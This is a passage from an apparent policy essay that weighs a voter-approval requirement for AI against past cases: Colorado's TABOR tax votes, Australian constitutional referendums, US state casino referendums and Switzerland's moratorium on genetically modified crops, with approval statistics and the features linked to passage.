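Colorado's Taxpayer's Bill of Rights (TABOR) closely resembles a mandate requirement for AI. Under it, other limits on government revenue, spending and debt "may be weakened only by future voter approval". Voters added it to the state constitution in 1992 with 53.7% in favor. State and local governments can cut taxes on their own, but they need voter approval to create a tax, raise a rate, extend an expiring tax or take on long-term debt. They must also refund any revenue above a set limit unless voters let them keep it.

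The rule has not prevented votes. Ballotpedia's *Colorado Taxpayer's Bill of Rights (TABOR)* counts 42 statewide measures to raise revenue through 2025, more than one a year. Mata (2019), in the Colorado Municipal League's newsletter, gives approval rates for towns and cities from 1993 to November 2019.

| Type of measure | Approved |
|---|---|
| All 42 statewide measures (Ballotpedia) | 38% |
| The 23 that legislators put on the ballot (Ballotpedia) | 65% |
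| The 19 that citizens put on the ballot by petition (Ballotpedia) | 5% |
| Municipal requests to keep revenue (Mata) | 87% |
| Municipal requests to borrow (Mata) | 70% |
| Municipal tax questions (Mata) | 61% |

The statewide total mixes taxes, borrowing and requests to keep revenue, so the gap between 38% and 87% partly reflects what voters were deciding. Voters probably mind giving up a refund less than paying a new tax. In 2019 Colorado Springs voters let the city keep extra revenue for its parks, a use they could easily picture. It is less clear why legislators' measures succeed. Legislators may write more moderate proposals than campaigners do, or they may only refer measures they expect to pass.

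School funding in Colorado shows how long approval can take. About 63% of voters rejected a tax increase for schools in 2011, and about 66% rejected a larger one in 2013, according to Education Next's *Colorado School Funding Hike Goes Down in Flames*. Two more measures failed in 2018 and 2019. In November 2026, voters approved Amendment 87, which taxes high incomes at higher rates, and Proposition NN, which lets the state keep about $500 million more next year. Amendment 87 got 51.7% of the vote and Proposition NN got 57%, according to Gonzales (2026) in *Two Successful Ballot Measures Reverse Years of Education Funding Failures in Colorado*.

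Amendment 87 is narrower than the 2018 measure, which would have raised taxes on individuals earning more than $150,000. It raises them only on taxable income above $500,000 and cuts them for most people. It could still bring in up to $2 billion in 2028, so the number of people who have to pay may matter more than the total. In 2025, 58% of voters approved a much smaller increase of $95 million a year, which affected households earning $300,000 or more and paid for free school meals (Bloomberg Government's *Coloradans Back Tax Hike for High Earners to Fund School Meals* (2025)).

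Gonzales also cites a wave of Democratic votes, recent budget cuts and a chart on the ballot showing that most taxpayers would save money. The head of the state teachers' union thought annual audits had reassured voters about Proposition NN. *Younger Colorado Voters Tended to Favor Recent Tax Ballot Measures* (Wilson, 2026) describes an exit poll of 606 voters in which 68% of those under 45 supported Amendment 87, compared with 38% of older voters. The amendment would have failed with fewer young people in the electorate.

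Amendment 87 also passed despite opposition from the Democratic governor, Jared Polis, and the Democrat elected to succeed him, Phil Weiser, according to *Colorado's blue wave delivers historic income tax overhaul* (Alvarez, 2026). It would have failed under the 55% threshold that applies to many constitutional measures in Colorado, but a measure that only removes text from the constitution needs just a simple majority. El Semanario (2026) explained that the tax measure qualified for the lower threshold because it repealed the requirement for a single tax rate and put the new rates in an ordinary law.

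Officials have found ways to raise money without a tax vote. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, a think tank that opposes TABOR, reports that the rule led to significant increases in fees. TABOR also exempts government-owned businesses that get less than 10% of their revenue from state and local grants. People can also argue over whether a tax is "new", because Colorado's Supreme Court has suggested that a new tax is one on a new class of goods or activity, rather than a change to an existing tax (JD Supra). A mandate requirement for AI would invite a similar dispute, because a company could describe a far more capable model as an update to one the public had already accepted.

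### Constitutional change in Australia

An amendment to Australia's national constitution needs a majority of voters nationwide and majorities in at least four of the six states. Mills of the Australian Parliamentary Library writes that the framers meant people to be able to alter the constitution as needed. But voters have approved only 8 of 45 proposals (18%), and none since 1977. *Getting to Yes* (Kildea, 2025) contrasts this with referendums on state constitutions, in which voters have approved 9 of 12 proposals.

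The double majority requirement accounts for only five of the 37 proposals that failed. According to the Australian Electoral Commission's list of results, those five won more than half the national vote but too few states. In 1977, for instance, 62% voted to hold elections for both houses of parliament on the same day, but the proposal won a majority in only three states. If a simple national majority had been enough, 13 of the 45 proposals (29%) would have passed and 32 would still have failed.

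Agreement between the main parties made a much larger difference. Kildea reports that 8 of the 11 national proposals with bipartisan support passed, while the other 34 all failed. In the states, voters approved all seven proposals that had bipartisan support and two of the five that did not. Two Queensland proposals are fairly comparable. In 1991 the government proposed parliamentary terms of up to four years. The main opposition party wanted four-year terms with a three-year minimum and campaigned against the proposal, which failed with 48.8% of the vote. In 2016 the opposition supported a proposal for fixed four-year terms, and it passed with 53%.

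These figures probably exaggerate what party leaders can achieve by agreeing. Parties agree more easily on changes that few people oppose, and such changes would do well even without party agreement. Bipartisan support also leaves the "no" side with little money or publicity. That may not happen in a vote on AI, because companies, unions and campaign groups could all pay for a campaign.

In several cases, Australians rejected a broad proposal and later accepted part of it:

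| Rejected proposal | Yes vote | Later, narrower proposal | Yes vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Powers over 14 subjects for five years, including health, family allowances and Aboriginal people (1944) | 46% | Power over social services (1946) | 54% |
| The same 14 powers (1944) | 46% | Laws for Aboriginal people, and counting them in the population (1967) | 91% |
| Referendum votes for people in the territories, and a lower threshold for amendments (1974) | 48% | Referendum votes for people in the territories (1977) | 78% |

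Approval came after 2, 23 and 3 years. Resubmitting much the same proposal was less successful. Voters refused to give the national government power over monopolies in 1911, 1913 and 1919. However, Kildea finds no sign that voters in state referendums preferred modest changes to ambitious ones, except that they twice refused to abolish the upper house of a state parliament.

Australia's national government eventually gained some of the powers that voters had refused it. In 2006 the High Court upheld a national system of workplace law based on parliament's existing power over corporations, although voters had repeatedly refused to extend parliament's power over employment.

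Queensland voters rejected abolition of the state's upper house in 1917, with 39% in favor. Five years later, after supporters of abolition had been given enough seats, the house voted to abolish itself.

Before the 1930 election, a conservative government in New South Wales passed a law forbidding abolition of the state's upper house without a referendum, because the Labor Party wanted to abolish the house. Labor then won and tried to repeal the law through parliament, but the courts stopped it. Voters rejected abolition in a 1961 referendum, with 42% in favor. The US Congress could not use an ordinary statute on AI to bind its successors in this way.

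### Casinos in American states

Some US states need voters' consent to expand casino gambling, usually because their constitutions restrict it. There seems to be no national count of these votes, but voters in individual states have shown the same mix of refusal and eventual approval. In 1974, New Jersey's voters rejected a proposal to allow casinos throughout the state. Two years later they approved casinos only in Atlantic City, with the tax revenue going to programs for elderly and disabled residents. In 2016 they rejected casinos in the north of the state by more than three to one.

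Ohio voters rejected casinos or slot machines in 1990, 1996, 2006 and 2008, then approved four casinos in specified cities in 2009 with 53% of the vote. State officials later allowed racetracks to install slot-like machines run by the state lottery without another referendum.

In Colorado, sports betting needed majorities statewide and in each of the three towns that already had casinos. It won all four in 2019, and the tax on it paid for water projects. Voters had rejected citizens' initiatives for video lottery machines in 2003 and for gambling at horse tracks in 2014. The successful proposals in New Jersey and Colorado kept gambling mostly to places that wanted it or already had it, although Colorado also allowed betting online. Casino companies and state officials seeking revenue had strong reasons to keep asking voters for approval, whereas hardly anyone was trying to build a nuclear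 plant in Oregon.

### Switzerland's moratorium on genetically modified crops

Restrictions can also outlast their planned end even when no law requires a popular vote to lift them. In November 2005, 55.7% of Swiss voters approved a five-year moratorium on growing genetically modified crops commercially. The moratorium allowed research and would have expired by default in 2010.

The Swiss parliament has repeatedly extended the moratorium on genetically modified crops, most recently to the end of 2030. A national research program reported in 2012 that it found no harm to health or the environment from genetically modified plants, but parliament still prolonged the ban. Swiss farmers saw little to gain from the crops, and many consumers did not want them. The moratorium was still in force in 2026, 16 years after its original end date.

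Opponents could have forced a referendum on an extension by collecting 50,000 signatures within 100 days, but they never did, so the share of voters who would have kept the ban is unknown. The case weakens the argument that a mandate requirement would be the main cause of any long restriction on AI, since elected officials may keep one in place themselves. It also shows that an end date is a limited safeguard, because legislators can keep postponing it.

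### Features that went with approval

In these cases, changes passed most reliably when leaders agreed on them, but Amendment 87 shows that voters can approve a change without such agreement. Agreement looks difficult on AI because many voters trust neither party on the issue, and some politicians could gain from opposing whichever side proposed looser rules.

Narrower proposals often did better, as in the Australian pairs and in New Jersey. A mandate requirement that allowed separate votes on uses such as AI for medical research would probably produce more approvals than one that asked voters to lift a whole ban at once. People also seem readier to agree when they can see a benefit, such as free school meals. In Kildea's evidence, state voters tended to reject proposals that seemed to make politicians less accountable. AI companies could face the same difficulty, because dropping a safety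 review could look like a similar loss of control.

The threshold can decide the result even when opinion has changed a great deal. Under a two-thirds rule, Switzerland would have refused women the vote in 1971, when 65.7% voted in favor. The same rule would have defeated both of Colorado's 2026 measures and six of the 17 proposals that Australians have approved nationally and in the states. The two-thirds rule that campaigners have proposed for data centers in Massachusetts would therefore block many changes that most voters want.

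Local trials are the hardest feature to copy for AI. The canton of Geneva could let women vote without risk to other cantons, but a dangerous AI model might cause harm beyond the place that allowed it. Trials would work better for limited uses of AI, such as diagnosis in one state's hospitals.

This evidence comes from only a few places, and the features tend to occur together, so nobody can tell how much each one contributed. A proposal with bipartisan support is often uncontroversial too, and officials usually choose which proposals reach the ballot. Voters in these cases also knew roughly what they were approving. Men in Switzerland could see how women's suffrage worked in a neighboring country, and Coloradans can vote to lower a tax they regret. Voters asked to allow superintelligence would have no earlier example to study, and they might not be able to reverse a mistake.
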